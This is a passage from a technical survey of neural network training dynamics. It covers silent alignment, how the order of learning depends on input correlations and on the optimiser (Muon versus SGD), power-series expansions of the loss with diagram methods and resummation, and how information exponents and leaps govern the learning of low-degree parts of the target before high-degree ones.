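This also happens in at least some nonlinear networks. Atanasov and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network on 1,000 whitened images of handwritten zeros and ones. The kernel aligned with the labels around t = 50, and the loss began to fall around t = 300. Regression with the final kernel closely matched the network's predictions on test images, but regression with the initial kernel did not.

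With several outputs, the weakest direction must also align before the strongest one noticeably affects the loss. For singular values 2 and 0.5 and a starting strength of 10⁻⁸, the weaker direction aligns by about t = 2 and the network has learned half of the stronger one by t = 4.8, so the margin is not large. In linear networks with three or more layers, shrinking the initial weights increases the alignment time at the same rate as the learning time, but alignment still came first in the simulations.

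Whether the layers align also depends on the starting weights. For data on a single line, Xu and Ziyin find that the cosine between the two layers' weights always changes monotonically, but it can fall as well as rise. If the layers start aligned and the predictions are too large, training can shrink the predictions partly by making the layers less aligned.

### Learning many directions at once

The results above concern a few directions. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (Martin, Bach and Biroli, October 2026) works out the case where the number of directions grows with the size of the network. The numbers of inputs (d), neurons and outputs go to infinity in fixed proportion. The inputs are whitened, which requires at least d examples, and the nonzero singular values of M form a continuous spectrum that stays away from zero.

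The analysis uses special starting weights: all output weights are exactly zero, and the hidden weight vectors are random, mutually perpendicular and of length √(2ρ). The small number ρ is a squared weight scale, so log(1/ρ) is roughly 2 log(1/α). There are fewer neurons than inputs. With as many neurons as inputs, perpendicular weight vectors would give Z the right singular directions from the start, and there would be no alignment to study. For these starting weights, a formula that goes back to Fukumizu in 1998 gives the weights at every time, and random matrix theory gives the large-d limit.

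For small ρ, training has two phases. In the first, at times of order one, the singular directions of Z turn towards those of M while the loss stays at its initial value. If the network has more neurons than M has nonzero singular values, the misalignment decays exponentially, at a rate set by the smallest of these values. If it has fewer, the network can keep only the strongest directions, and the misalignment decays like 1/t, because many singular values lie just above and just below the cutoff and their directions take a long time to separate.

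The second phase takes place at times of order log(1/ρ). Write t = c·log(1/ρ). By this time the network has learned every singular value above the threshold

1/(2c)

and has learned essentially nothing of those below it, as long as it has enough neurons. The excess loss is then half the sum of the squares of the singular values still below the threshold, with no contribution from misalignment. Stopping training early therefore limits the rank of the learned map, in the same way as a narrower hidden layer would.

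The threshold passes a given σ at time t = log(1/ρ)/(2σ). For ρ = 10⁻⁸, log(1/ρ) is 18.4, so the network learns a singular value of 2 at about t = 4.6 and a singular value of 0.5 at about t = 18.4. The logistic curves for these two values, started at s₀ = 10⁻⁸, reach their halfway points at t = 4.8 and t = 17.7. The rule therefore gets the order right and the times to within about 4%.

However, the real transitions are much more gradual than a threshold. On the same curves, the stronger direction rises from 10% to 90% between t = 4.2 and 5.3, and the weaker one between 15.5 and 19.9. Between these two rises, the excess loss stays near 0.125, down from 2.125 at the start. With only a few singular values, the loss falls in steps like these and plateaus near a saddle point after each one (general networks can show similar sequences). As the number of singular values grows, the steps merge into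 a front that moves smoothly down the spectrum.

Martin and colleagues checked the theory with gradient descent at d = 500, using 500 outputs, 375 neurons and a matrix M with 275 nonzero singular values. Each curve is an average over ten runs. The alignment errors for decreasing ρ fell onto the single curve they had derived for ρ → 0 when plotted against t. The losses fell onto a single curve only when plotted against t/log(1/ρ). At ρ = 10⁻⁸, histograms showed the network learning the singular values from the largest down.

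This strongly supports the mathematics, but the limit is far from ordinary training. The comparison between the full spectrum and the limiting formula used ρ = 10⁻⁴⁰, which means weight vectors of length about 10⁻²⁰. The theory also describes only how the network fits its training data. Learning the largest singular values first helps on new data only if they come from real structure and the small ones come from sampling noise.

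### What changes when inputs are correlated

Without whitening, the order of learning also depends on how much the inputs vary in each direction. If Σ = E[xxᵀ] is not the identity, M − Z in the training equations becomes M − ZΣ. The best linear map is then MΣ⁻¹, whose singular directions generally differ from those of M.

The easiest case is when the input directions of M are also principal components of the inputs. The directions still decouple, and the logistic equation becomes

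ṡ = 2s(σ − λs),

where λ is the variance of the inputs along the direction. The learned strength ends at σ/λ, but σ still sets the pace. Suppose that one output equals x₁ and another equals 3x₂, with variance 9 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. The singular values are 9 and 3, so the network learns x₁ about three times sooner, even though its coefficient is smaller. After whitening, both singular values are 3 and the network learns both at the same time. Saxe and colleagues found that the handwritten digits of MNIST approximately satisfy this alignment condition.

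If the directions do not match, the weights first align with the wrong direction. For example, with a single output y = x₁ + x₂ and the same variances, early training pulls the hidden weights towards E[yx] = (9, 1), 39 degrees away from the correct direction (1, 1). A network whose weights stayed in this direction could still fit 92% of the variance of y, so most of the fall in the loss can happen before the weights point the right way.

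Atanasov and colleagues prove that such a network has to realign while the loss is falling, so its alignment is no longer silent. They tested this with ReLU networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, whitened to different degrees. The less they whitened the images, the longer the kernel kept changing direction while the loss fell, and the less well the final kernel reproduced the network. Even without strong whitening, the final kernel reproduced the network far better than the initial kernel did.

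Martin and colleagues expect the first phase to occur even without whitening, because Σ enters the equations only through the output, which is still close to zero. The weights would then align early with the directions of M, as before. But the spectrum of M would no longer fix the order of learning in advance, since the order could depend on the path training takes.

### The order depends on the optimiser

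The network learns the strongest direction first because that direction has the largest gradient. An optimiser that discards differences in gradient size between directions should therefore remove this order. Muon, which developers have used to train language models such as DeepSeek-V4, nearly does this by setting all nonzero singular values of each weight matrix's gradient approximately to one. Spectral gradient descent is an idealised version of Muon that has no momentum and sets these values exactly to one.

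For one direction that starts near zero, the equations under spectral gradient flow are ȧ = 1 and ḃ = 1 until s reaches σ. The learned strength is therefore s = t², which reaches σ at t = √σ. For singular values 2 and 0.5, the times are 1.4 and 0.7. Both directions grow at the same rate from the start, so the weaker one finishes first because its σ is smaller, and there is no plateau that lengthens as the initial weights shrink. Only the order can be compared with gradient flow, because time is measured in different units. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) states this result, credits it to Vasudeva and colleagues, and tests the drawbacks of losing the strongest-first order.

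In one experiment, the hidden layer of a linear network had to connect seven input sources to seven output sources. The underlying task was the same for every pair, but training covered only 14 of the 49 pairs. Training with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples, produced a hidden layer of rank about four, the true dimension of the task, and the network worked on the unseen pairs. Training with spectral gradient descent fitted the training pairs equally well but produced a hidden layer of much higher rank, and the network failed on the unseen pairs. A small transformer gave a similar result. It learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. When trained with SGD, it could also count in unseen steps of −2 almost as well as in steps of 2, but when trained with Muon it could not.

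Strongest-first learning can also be a disadvantage. Dragutinović and colleagues added a bright pixel to MNIST images, whose position gave away the digit, and then tested the networks on images without it. SGD reached the higher peak accuracy when the pixel was faint, because it learned the digit shapes first, but Muon did better when a brighter pixel made the shortcut the stronger feature. These are small tasks, and in two of them a single shared rule was the right answer by design, which favours an optimiser that builds up rank slowly. They show that giving up strongest-first learning can hurt, but provide little evidence of how much it hurts in language models.

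It is also unclear whether real Muon training loses the order completely. *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) derives the average dynamics when the gradients are noisy, as they are with small batches, and finds that one-by-one learning returns. The reason is easiest to see when the weight matrix is a single number, because the spectral step then keeps only the sign of the gradient. If the noise is much larger than the gradient, the sign is right only slightly more than half the time, and the average step is roughly proportional to the gradient, as in ordinary gradient descent. But Dragutinović and colleagues also used batches in the task with seven sources, and spectral gradient descent still failed, so batch noise is not always enough to restore the order.

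The evidence from more realistic models is mixed. *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026) reports that Muon reached a lower validation loss than AdamW, a standard optimiser, when training a small language model, but that AdamW did better on a small image transformer. Its explanation is that flat updates help when a task needs many directions to stay active at once.

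## The full power series of the loss and where it converges

The approximations so far kept only the lowest powers of t or of the weights. Keeping every power of t gives a series whose coefficients in principle determine the whole training curve, including the part after the output stops being small. But a Taylor series can stop converging partway through training, even when the curve is smooth.

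### A smooth curve with a finite radius

The logistic curve for one direction of a linear network, s(t) = σe^(2σt) / (e^(2σt) − 1 + σ/s₀), already has this problem. Its denominator is never zero at a real time, but at some complex times it is, and s is infinite there. A Taylor series around t = 0 converges only up to the distance of the nearest such point. Write L = log(σ/s₀ − 1). Because e^(iπ) = −1, the nearest points are t = (L ± iπ)/(2σ), and the radius of convergence is

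√(L² + π²) / (2σ).

The network has learned half of the direction at t = L/(2σ), slightly before the radius of convergence. For σ = 2 and s₀ = 10⁻⁴, it reaches this midpoint at t = 2.48. The radius is 2.60, and by then the network has learned 62% of the direction. The power series of the loss has the same radius, so adding more terms cannot make it describe the rest of the learning.

At the midpoint, the series converges slowly. Its terms shrink by only about 5% per degree and keep the same sign for about ten degrees at a time, so the partial sums swing widely. The correct value is 0.5σ, but the degree-15 polynomial gives 0.79σ and the degree-25 polynomial gives 0.32σ. It takes about 100 terms to be sure of an error below 1%. This number grows roughly as L², so for s₀ = 10⁻⁸ it is about 360.

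*Ghosts of Softmax* (Sao, 2026) expands the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classification, in the length of a single training step instead of in training time, and derives a similar formula for the radius of convergence. For two classes whose scores change linearly along the step, the radius is √(δ² + π²)/Δ, where δ is the gap between the scores and Δ is the rate at which the gap changes. In tests on six small trained networks, steps shorter than the lower bound π/Δ never destroyed a network's accuracy, but some longer steps did.

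The coefficients of a power series can determine a function even where the series diverges. For example, the series 1 − t + t² − … diverges for t > 1, but it is the expansion of 1/(1 + t), which is finite for every positive t. Finding such a formula from the coefficients is called resummation. We need all the coefficients to do this for a training curve.

### Counting the coefficients with diagrams

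*Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev, 2026) computes the leading part of these coefficients for models that build a tensor, an array of numbers with two or more indices, as a sum of m products. With two indices, the model is a two-layer linear network with m neurons and d inputs that learns to copy its input to its output. With three indices, each neuron multiplies two linear functions of separate inputs, and the task is closely related to modular addition. The target is always the identity tensor, whose entries are 1 where all indices are equal and 0 elsewhere. The initial weights are independent Gaussians with standard deviation α.

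The simplest example has two indices and equal weights in both layers, so the output matrix is f_ij = Σ_k w_ki w_kj. Its loss is

½ Σ_ij (f_ij − δ_ij)² = ½D − R + d/2,

where δ_ij is the identity matrix, R is the sum of w_ki² over all weights, and D is the sum of w_ki w_kj w_k′i w_k′j over i, j, k and k′. R comes from the interaction between the network and the target, and D comes from the network alone.

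We can draw such a sum as a diagram with a node for each summed index and an edge for each weight. The diagram for R has one neuron node and one coordinate node, joined by two edges. The diagram for D is a loop of four edges that alternates between two neuron nodes and two coordinate nodes.

Under gradient flow with learning rate one, any quantity G changes at the rate

dG/dt = −Σ_ki (∂G/∂w_ki)(∂L/∂w_ki),

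where L is now the loss. Differentiating by w_ki deletes an edge from a diagram. Multiplying the two derivatives and summing over k and i joins the loose ends. Each time derivative therefore merges the current diagram with those of the loss: delete one edge from each, glue the ends together, and add up all the ways of doing so.

For example, R has two edges, so there are four ways to merge it with another copy of R. Each leaves two nodes joined by two edges, so the result is 4R. If we drop D from the loss, this gives dR/dt = 4R, so R grows as e^(4t). This is the linearised early flow, because dropping D replaces the residual with the target. Mergers with D add corrections that eventually stop the growth.

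The last step is to average over the initial weights. For Gaussian weights, Wick's theorem says that the average of a product is a sum over all ways of pairing its factors. Two paired edges contribute α² if they are the same weight and zero otherwise, so pairing them forces their end nodes to coincide. Each remaining coordinate node then gives a factor d, and each remaining neuron node a factor m. The loop D has three pairings, which give

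E[D] = (d²m + dm² + dm)α⁴.

Yarotsky and colleagues prove that every coefficient of the average loss is a polynomial in d, m and α² for this target and a wider class of similar targets.

### Learning regimes from the dominant terms

When d and m are large, a few terms outweigh the rest. In E[D], the term dm is always negligible, d²m dominates if d is much larger than m, and dm² dominates if m is much larger than d. For the identity target, Yarotsky and colleagues find the terms that can dominate at every order in t, except in symmetric models with an odd number of indices. If each term is plotted by its powers of d, m and α, these terms form a flat polygon. Each side or corner of the polygon corresponds to a way of scaling d, m and α together, and so to a learning regime. For the ordinary linear network, with separate weights in the two layers, the main regimes are:

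| Initial weights and width | Copies of R in the dominant terms | Regime |
|---|---|---|
| dα² large, m comparable to d | none | free evolution |
| mα² large, dmα⁴ at most of order one | none or two | lazy |
| mα² of order one, m much larger than d | two or more | mean-field |
| mα² small, m comparable to d | as many as possible | small initial weights |

In free evolution, the initial output is so large that the target is negligible beside it, and for most of training the network only shrinks its output towards zero. Each copy of R brings in the target once, so with at most two copies the loss is at most quadratic in the target. The learned output is then linear in the target, as in a kernel method with a fixed kernel. Mean-field training, in which the hidden weights change substantially, has no such limit on the number of copies. The name comes from a description in which each neuron responds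 only to the combined output of all the others.

In the table's conditions, dmα⁴ is the ratio of the initial output's squared size to the target's. The initial tangent kernel fits the target at a rate of about mα², while the weights grow at a rate of about one, so if mα² is large, the network fits the target before its weights have changed much. With d = 100 and m = 10,000, α = 0.01 gives mean-field training and α = 0.03 is already close to lazy. With the small initial weights in the last row, the loss has only one plateau, because this target's singular values are all equal.

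The symmetric network has no lazy regime. Yarotsky and colleagues show that, with two indices, some entries of its tangent kernel are also entries of its output. The kernel can therefore be the same after training as before only if the output is also unchanged, which would mean the network has learned nothing.

### Summing the series

The series is easiest to sum for free evolution in a linear network with far fewer neurons than inputs. The dominant terms add up to

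E[L(t)] / E[L(0)] = 1 − 2ct + 3(ct)² − 4(ct)³ + … = 1/(1 + ct)², with c = 2dα².

The series converges only while ct < 1, and the loss has fallen to a quarter of its initial value by ct = 1. The formula on the right continues to hold at all later times. When there are few neurons, their random weight vectors are nearly perpendicular, so each neuron shrinks independently, and solving the equation for one neuron directly gives the same result.

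For harder cases, Yarotsky and colleagues turn the counting of diagrams into a differential equation. In the symmetric two-index model, every merger produces a closed loop. A loop with 2j edges can merge with R in 4j ways, which leave its length unchanged, and with D in 8j ways, which add two edges. These counts give a recursion for the coefficients at each order from those at the previous order. When all the coefficients are collected in one power series, where x tracks the order in time and z tracks the length of the loop, the recursion becomes a partial differential equation. Because it is first-order, it reduces to an ordinary differential equation along the curves dz/dx = 4z(1 − z).

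Because the target is the identity, each eigenvalue λ of the output matrix again follows a logistic equation, λ̇ = 4λ(1 − λ), independently of the others. One could therefore also find the loss in this case without diagrams, by averaging logistic curves over the eigenvalues of a random initial matrix. The diagrams are more valuable with three or more indices, where no such eigenvalue decomposition exists.

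The two-index solution holds for any ratio of m to d. It matches simulations very closely for d = 512 and m = 256, 512 or 1,024 neurons, and it correctly predicts a final loss of (d − m)/2 when there are too few neurons to fit the target. In another simulated case, with m = d and dα² = 1, the largest initial eigenvalue is close to 4 and the power series converges only up to about t = 0.07, but the resummed formula follows the simulation until the loss approaches zero.

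Yarotsky and colleagues also solve free evolution for higher orders, where the order is the number of indices. With many neurons, the loss falls as a power of time in symmetric models of even order but exponentially in models with separate weights. Simulations of both types agree with the formulas. In the lazy regime, they find that the series for each output entry approaches that of simple exponential learning. This suggests that the kernel stays fixed, which they leave as a conjecture.

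### Where resummation fails

The symmetric model of order four shows how resummation can fail. In its dominant terms, each weight follows ẇ = 4w³, apart from a shared damping factor. Without the damping, a weight that starts at w₀ becomes infinite at t = 1/(8w₀²). A Gaussian can produce arbitrarily large starting weights, so the average is infinite at every positive time, even with the damping. The coefficients grow factorially, so the radius of convergence is zero. In the real network, each weight's effect on its own part of the residual stops such growth, but the dominant terms leave this effect out.

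Yarotsky and colleagues apply Borel summation, which writes each factorial as an integral and adds up the series inside the integral. The result is finite only for t ≤ 0, so it describes gradient ascent, in which the weights move uphill on the loss. It predicts that the output shrinks to zero when d³α⁴ is below a threshold and that the loss diverges in finite time when d³α⁴ is above it. Simulations with d = 64 confirm the threshold. Yarotsky and colleagues leave ordinary training of this model to later work.

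For a fixed network and fixed starting weights, the loss has a Taylor series with a positive radius of convergence. Averaging over starting weights and letting the network grow can destroy convergence, and Yarotsky and colleagues do not know in general when summing the limiting coefficients gives the limit of the true loss. Where resummation works, their evidence is mostly agreement with simulations rather than a proof.

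### Earlier expansions and the choice of target

Two earlier expansions also follow training through repeated time derivatives, but start from the infinite-width lazy limit. Huang and Yau (2019), in *Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy*, show that the rate of change of the tangent kernel depends on a kernel with three inputs, whose own rate of change depends on one with four inputs, and so on without end. The later kernels are small in wide networks with smooth activations, so Huang and Yau cut off the chain and prove that the resulting error stays small up to a time that grows with the width.

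Dyer and Gur-Ari (2019), in *Asymptotics of Wide Networks from Feynman Diagrams*, expand the tangent kernel itself as a Taylor series in time. They conjecture a rule for how fast averages of this kind shrink with width, and prove it for linear networks and for smooth networks with one hidden layer. The rule implies that every coefficient of the kernel's expected change shrinks at least as fast as 1/m. To conclude that the expected change also shrinks this fast, they have to assume that the series converges and that the sum can be exchanged with the large-width limit.

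In both expansions, feature learning appears as a small correction to a fixed kernel. Yarotsky and colleagues expand only in time and leave α, d and m free, so the same series covers lazy training and training in which the weights change completely. They also need the exact numerical factors of the dominant terms, because the powers of the width alone are not enough to sum the series.

This analysis reveals little about which features are learned first, mainly because all directions of its target, an identity tensor, are equally strong. The average loss therefore shows how quickly the network learns, but not the order in which it learns the directions. Yarotsky and colleagues expect the method to extend to targets with one stronger direction and to networks with polynomial activations, but they work out neither case. Activations such as ReLU would need a different approach, because the diagrams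 require the loss to be a polynomial in the weights.

For some targets with unequal strengths, the same researchers have since proved the order of learning without using the series. *Vanishing Initialization Turns Diagonal Tensor Gradient Flow into Greedy Matching* (Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev, 2026) considers diagonal tensors of order three and above in the limit where the initial weights go to zero. It computes when each neuron would grow large in each target direction if nothing interfered, and shows that these times determine the order in which the network learns the directions. The times depend on the random initial weights as well as on the strengths, so the network can learn a weaker direction first, however small the initial weights are.

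## Gaussian inputs: low-degree parts of the target come first

In a linear network, the order of learning depends mainly on how strong each direction is. A nonlinear target also has parts of different degree, such as the linear and quadratic parts of y = 0.5x₁ + (x₂² − 1) in the earlier worked example. If the inputs are independent standard Gaussians, we can split any target into parts of different degree that do not mix in the early training equations. The network usually learns the low-degree parts first, because a neuron with random weights correlates very weakly with the high-degree parts.

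### Splitting the force on a neuron by degree

The split uses Hermite polynomials. After the constant He₀(z) = 1, the first four are

He₁(z) = z

He₂(z) = z² − 1

He₃(z) = z³ − 3z

He₄(z) = z⁴ − 6z² + 3.

For a standard Gaussian z, any two different Hermite polynomials He_j and He_k are uncorrelated. For example, the average of He₁He₃ is E[z⁴] − 3E[z²] = 3 − 3 = 0. Dividing He_k by √(k!) gives a polynomial h_k whose average square is one, and every function of z with finite variance is a sum of multiples of the h_k. The cube z³ equals He₃ + 3He₁, and its linear part, 3He₁, accounts for 60% of its variance.

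Take a single-index target y = g(u·x) with g = Σ g_k h_k, and one neuron with activation σ = Σ s_k h_k, a weight vector w of length one and an output weight of one. In this section, m = w·u is the neuron's overlap with the target direction, not the number of neurons. For Gaussian inputs, the average of h_j(w·x) h_k(u·x) is m^k if j = k and zero otherwise. The neuron's utility E[yσ(w·x)] is therefore

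U = g₀s₀ + g₁s₁m + g₂s₂m² + g₃s₃m³ + …

If w moves uphill on U and keeps its length, the overlap follows

dm/dt = (1 − m²)(g₁s₁ + 2g₂s₂m + 3g₃s₃m² + …).

While m is small, a degree-k part with g_k s_k = 1 contributes k·m^(k−1) to this rate. In d dimensions, a random unit vector overlaps any given direction by about 1/√d, or 0.032 for d = 1,000. Solving dm/dt = k·m^(k−1) from this initial overlap gives the following times to reach an overlap of order one.

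| Degree k | Equation | Time for d = 1,000 | Time for d = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dm/dt = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | dm/dt = 2m | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| 3 | dm/dt = 3m² | 10 | 333 |
| 4 | dm/dt = 4m³ | 125 | 125,000 |

These are the escape-time formulas from the small-time expansion, with the overlap replacing the length of the weights. A high input dimension therefore has the same effect as a small initialisation scale, so a high-degree target produces a long plateau even if the weights start at an ordinary size.

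A weak low-degree part of the target can contribute more to early learning than a strong high-degree part. Suppose g₁s₁ = 0.1 and g₃s₃ = 1. If the activation has equal coefficients at both degrees, the linear part makes up only 1% of the target's variance. With d = 1,000, the linear part still contributes 0.1 to the initial rate, while the cubic part contributes only 0.003. With both parts present, m reaches order one at about t = 2.2, compared with about t = 10 for the cubic part alone.

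A given degree contributes only if both the target and the activation have a part of that degree. The ReLU equals half of z plus half of |z|, so its only odd part is the linear one, and a ReLU network without bias terms cannot learn He₃(u·x). The rate is also proportional to the neuron's output weight a, so for k ≥ 2 the overlap grows in size only if a·g_k·s_k·m^k is positive. At a random start, this holds for about half of the neurons, and the others turn away from the target direction.

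### The information exponent

The information exponent of a single-index target is the lowest degree k ≥ 1 with g_k ≠ 0. It is 1 for the ReLU, the sigmoid and z³, 2 for z² and |z|, and 3 for z³ − 3z. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, introduced it to count the examples needed in single-pass training, which takes one gradient step on each example and never uses it again. They trained a single neuron whose activation was the correct link function, so that it only had to find the direction u. Up to logarithmic factors, this takes

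- d examples for k = 1,
- d log d examples for k = 2,
- d^(k−1) examples for k ≥ 3.

They also proved that with far fewer examples the overlap stays near zero.

For k = 3, training needs more examples than the √d growth of the time in the table above might suggest, because the individual gradients are noisy. With step size δ/d, each example moves the overlap m by about (δ/d)·m^(k−1) in the right direction and by about δ/d in a random direction. After T steps the random moves add up to about δ√T/d, which must stay below the initial overlap of 1/√d, so δ can be at most √(d/T). Without noise, the search would take about d^(k/2)/δ steps. Setting this equal to T and using the largest allowed δ gives T = d^(k−1). For d = 1,000, that is a million examples for k = 3 and a billion for k = 4.

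Once the overlap is of order one, a number of examples proportional to d is enough to finish, whatever the exponent. For k ≥ 2, the initial search therefore uses nearly all the data. In simulations with d = 3,000, Ben Arous and colleagues used 300,000 examples for z² and 90 million for z³ − 3z. When they started the neuron at an overlap of 0.5, 1.5 million examples were more than enough for both.

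These counts apply to training that uses each example once. Reusing a batch changes which exponent matters, as the section on large gradient steps explains.

The assumption that the neuron has the correct activation also matters. If the products g_k s_k have different signs at different degrees, a single neuron can stop before it reaches the target direction. In one example by Ben Arous and colleagues, the loss is −m² + m⁴ plus a constant, so the neuron quickly turns to 45 degrees from the target direction and stays there. A two-layer network can avoid this by adjusting its output weights, but the analysis then has to follow both layers.

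### Staircases and leaps

For targets with several directions, the lowest degree is no longer enough to predict the difficulty. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compare two functions of three coordinates hidden among d:

z₁z₂z₃ and z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃.

The inputs here are random signs, +1 or −1, instead of Gaussians. Different products of distinct coordinates are then uncorrelated and take the place of Hermite polynomials. Any method with fixed features, such as a kernel method, needs on the order of d³ examples to learn either function. A two-layer network trained with SGD in the mean-field regime can learn the second function from a number of examples proportional to d, but not the first.

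The low-degree terms help because each one turns the next into an easier problem. Consider a neuron with output weight one and an activation whose derivatives at zero are all one. For the second function, the terms that start each stage are

ẇ₁ ≈ 1, ẇ₂ ≈ w₁, ẇ₃ ≈ w₁w₂.

If the weights start near zero, w₁ = t, w₂ = t²/2 and w₃ = t⁴/8, so w₃ reaches one at about t = 1.7, whatever the input dimension d. For z₁z₂z₃ alone, ẇ₁ ≈ w₂w₃, and likewise for the other two weights. If all three start at 1/√d, they reach one at about t = 31 for d = 1,000 and t = 999 for d = 1,000,000. They take longer in higher dimensions because they start smaller, and each weight grows slowly while the other two are small.

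A target has the merged-staircase property if we can order its products so that each adds at most one new coordinate. For example, z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ has the property, because the linear terms already include every coordinate in the last product. The target z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₃z₄ does not, because z₃z₄ adds two new coordinates at once. Abbe and colleagues prove that this property is necessary for learning from a number of examples proportional to d, and nearly sufficient. The exceptions are special choices of coefficients, such as those in some symmetric functions.

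*SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) defines the leap of a target, which measures how far a target without the property is from having it. The leap is the largest number of new coordinates that any one product adds, when the products are ordered to make this number as small as possible. So z₁z₂z₃ has leap 3 and the staircase has leap 1. For Gaussian inputs, each new coordinate is counted as many times as its degree in the product, so He₂(z₁) has leap 2, and the leap of a single-index target equals its information exponent. The earlier worked example, 0.5x₁ + (x₂² − 1), has leap 2 because its linear part does not contain x₂. By contrast, x₁ + x₁x₂ has leap 1.

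They conjecture that single-pass SGD needs about d^(max(leap − 1, 1)) examples, up to logarithmic factors and except for targets with special coefficients. The following cases show how much an intermediate term can reduce the number of examples needed.

| Target | Leap | Single-pass SGD | Kernel methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 4 | d³ | d⁴ |
| z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 2 | d | d⁴ |
| z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 1 | d | d⁴ |

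The information exponent describes only the first search, whereas the leap covers the whole of training, including later plateaus. Abbe and colleagues trained 300 neurons with d = 100 on a sum of four nested products with 1, 5, 9 and 14 coordinates. The network learned the products one after another, with a plateau before each. The first took roughly d steps. The next two, with leaps of 4, took roughly d³, and the last, with a leap of 5, took roughly d⁴.

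The experiment trained both layers with ordinary SGD, but the proof covers a more artificial procedure, which trains the hidden layer first with the output weights frozen and bounds the weights with a projection that only works if the hidden directions are coordinate axes. The proof also requires Gaussian inputs. The main theorem treats nested products in which every leap is at least 2, and shows that the hidden weights grow along all the relevant coordinates in about the conjectured number of steps. The shorter waits for smaller leaps follow only if the leaps increase during training and the step size changes from one leap to the next. The conjecture is therefore well supported but much broader than the proven results.

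### When the output layer trains faster

With a single direction, a network can still learn the link function piece by piece. Berthier, Montanari and Zhou (2024), in *Learning time-scales in two-layers neural networks*, study this for an unknown link function by training the output weights 1/ε times faster than the hidden weights, with ε small. They average the neurons' contributions, keep each hidden weight vector at length one, and let the input dimension and the width go to infinity. Every overlap then starts at exactly zero, and each neuron follows

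ε ȧ = r₀s₀ + r₁s₁m + r₂s₂m² + …

dm/dt = a(1 − m²)(r₁s₁ + 2r₂s₂m + 3r₃s₃m² + …)

where r_k = g_k − s_k⟨a·m^k⟩ is the unfitted part of degree k and the angle brackets denote the average over neurons. These equations keep the network's own output, so they remain valid after the early phase. The loss is half the sum of the r_k².

Since m = 0 at the start, only the constant term acts on the output weights. They shift together until ⟨a⟩ = g₀/s₀, which takes a time of order ε. The linear terms come next. With s₁g₁ > 0, they give ε ȧ ≈ s₁g₁m and dm/dt ≈ s₁g₁a, so both grow exponentially at the rate s₁g₁/√ε, with m about √ε times as large as a. (The average of a is already fixed, so the neurons spread out on both sides of it.) The network has fitted the linear part when ⟨am⟩ is of order one, which requires a ≈ ε^(−1/4) and m ≈ ε^(1/4). Growth by a factor of ε^(−1/4) at this rate takes a time of

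√ε · log(1/ε) / (4s₁g₁).

For ε = 10⁻⁶, the typical overlap is only about 0.03. The network fits the linear part with many neurons that are barely aligned with u and have large output weights.

The same reasoning gives the later times. Once the network has fitted degree l − 1, the term of degree l makes m grow at a relative rate of about a·m^(l−2), or ε^(−1/(2l)), so the predicted time is of order ε^(1/(2l)). The right-hand column uses ε = 10⁻⁶ and sets all unknown constants to one.

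| Part of the target | Predicted time | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | ε | 0.000001 |
| Linear | √ε · log(1/ε) / (4s₁g₁) | 0.0035 |
| Quadratic | ε^(1/4) | 0.032 |
| Cubic | ε^(1/6) | 0.10 |
| Degree 4 | ε^(1/8) | 0.18 |

Each part is also expected to appear within a window much shorter than the wait before it. But the waits become more similar as the degree rises, which makes the order hard to see. In simulations with ten ReLU neurons, Berthier and colleagues found clearly separate phases for the constant, linear and quadratic parts at ε = 10⁻⁶. Separating higher degrees would need a much smaller ε, which required too much computation to simulate.

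The dimension d dominated the search times above, but it does not appear in these times because the linear part of the target moves neurons off zero overlap without any initial advantage. If the constant and linear parts are both missing, the neurons stay at zero overlap and the predicted order fails. Berthier and colleagues expect that it may fail whenever any degree is missing from the target. Where the order holds, they prove that single-pass SGD reaches any fixed error with a number of examples proportional to d. In the lazy regime, learning the degree-l part alone takes more than d^l examples.

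Berthier and colleagues derived the times at which the constant and linear parts are learned, using a standard but non-rigorous method for equations with a small parameter. Gerbelot and Mourrat proved both results in July 2026, for infinite width, exact averages and positive Hermite coefficients at every degree. They recover the predicted time for the linear part, including the factor 1/(4s₁g₁), and show that a time of about ε log(1/ε)/s₀² is enough for the constant part's error to get close to ε.

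For the quadratic part, their results contradict a simplification behind the conjecture. Berthier and colleagues had obtained the higher-degree times from a model that keeps only the term currently being learned and ignores any further effect of the lower-degree terms. When the quadratic phase begins, a is of order ε^(−1/4) and m is of order ε^(1/4), so the quadratic term 2s₂g₂am changes the overlaps at a rate of order one. The remaining linear error r₁ is only of order ε^(1/4), but the equation multiplies it by a, so its contribution s₁ar₁ is also of order one and we cannot drop it.

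This leftover error holds the linear fit in place. As the quadratic term changes a and m, the average ⟨am⟩ would drift from g₁/s₁, but a small error r₁ immediately appears and pushes it back. The constant part holds ⟨a⟩ fixed in the same way. Gerbelot and Mourrat prove that a system with both averages held exactly fixed closely follows the training equations at the start of the quadratic phase. In their simulations, the model without the lower-degree terms predicted the quadratic part's explosive growth significantly too early.

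A linear part that the network has already learned thus speeds up learning of the quadratic part by enlarging the output weights, as in the earlier worked example, but it also restricts how the neurons can move, which is why only a small fraction of them grows large. The proof covers the weights only until they reach a fixed multiple of their size at the start of the phase, and it leaves out both higher degrees and the eventual shrinking of r₂. Whether the network learns the quadratic part after a time of order ε^(1/4) is still open.

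### Many directions and larger initial weights

Different degrees can also reveal different things about the same directions. Ren and Lee (2025), in *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models*, consider a sum of P identical functions of perpendicular directions,

y = φ(v₁·x) + … + φ(v_P·x),

where φ has a quadratic part and further parts of degree L and above, with L ≥ 3. Like the product target (u·x)(v·x) earlier, the quadratic part determines only the subspace that the directions span. A quartic part can single out the directions themselves.

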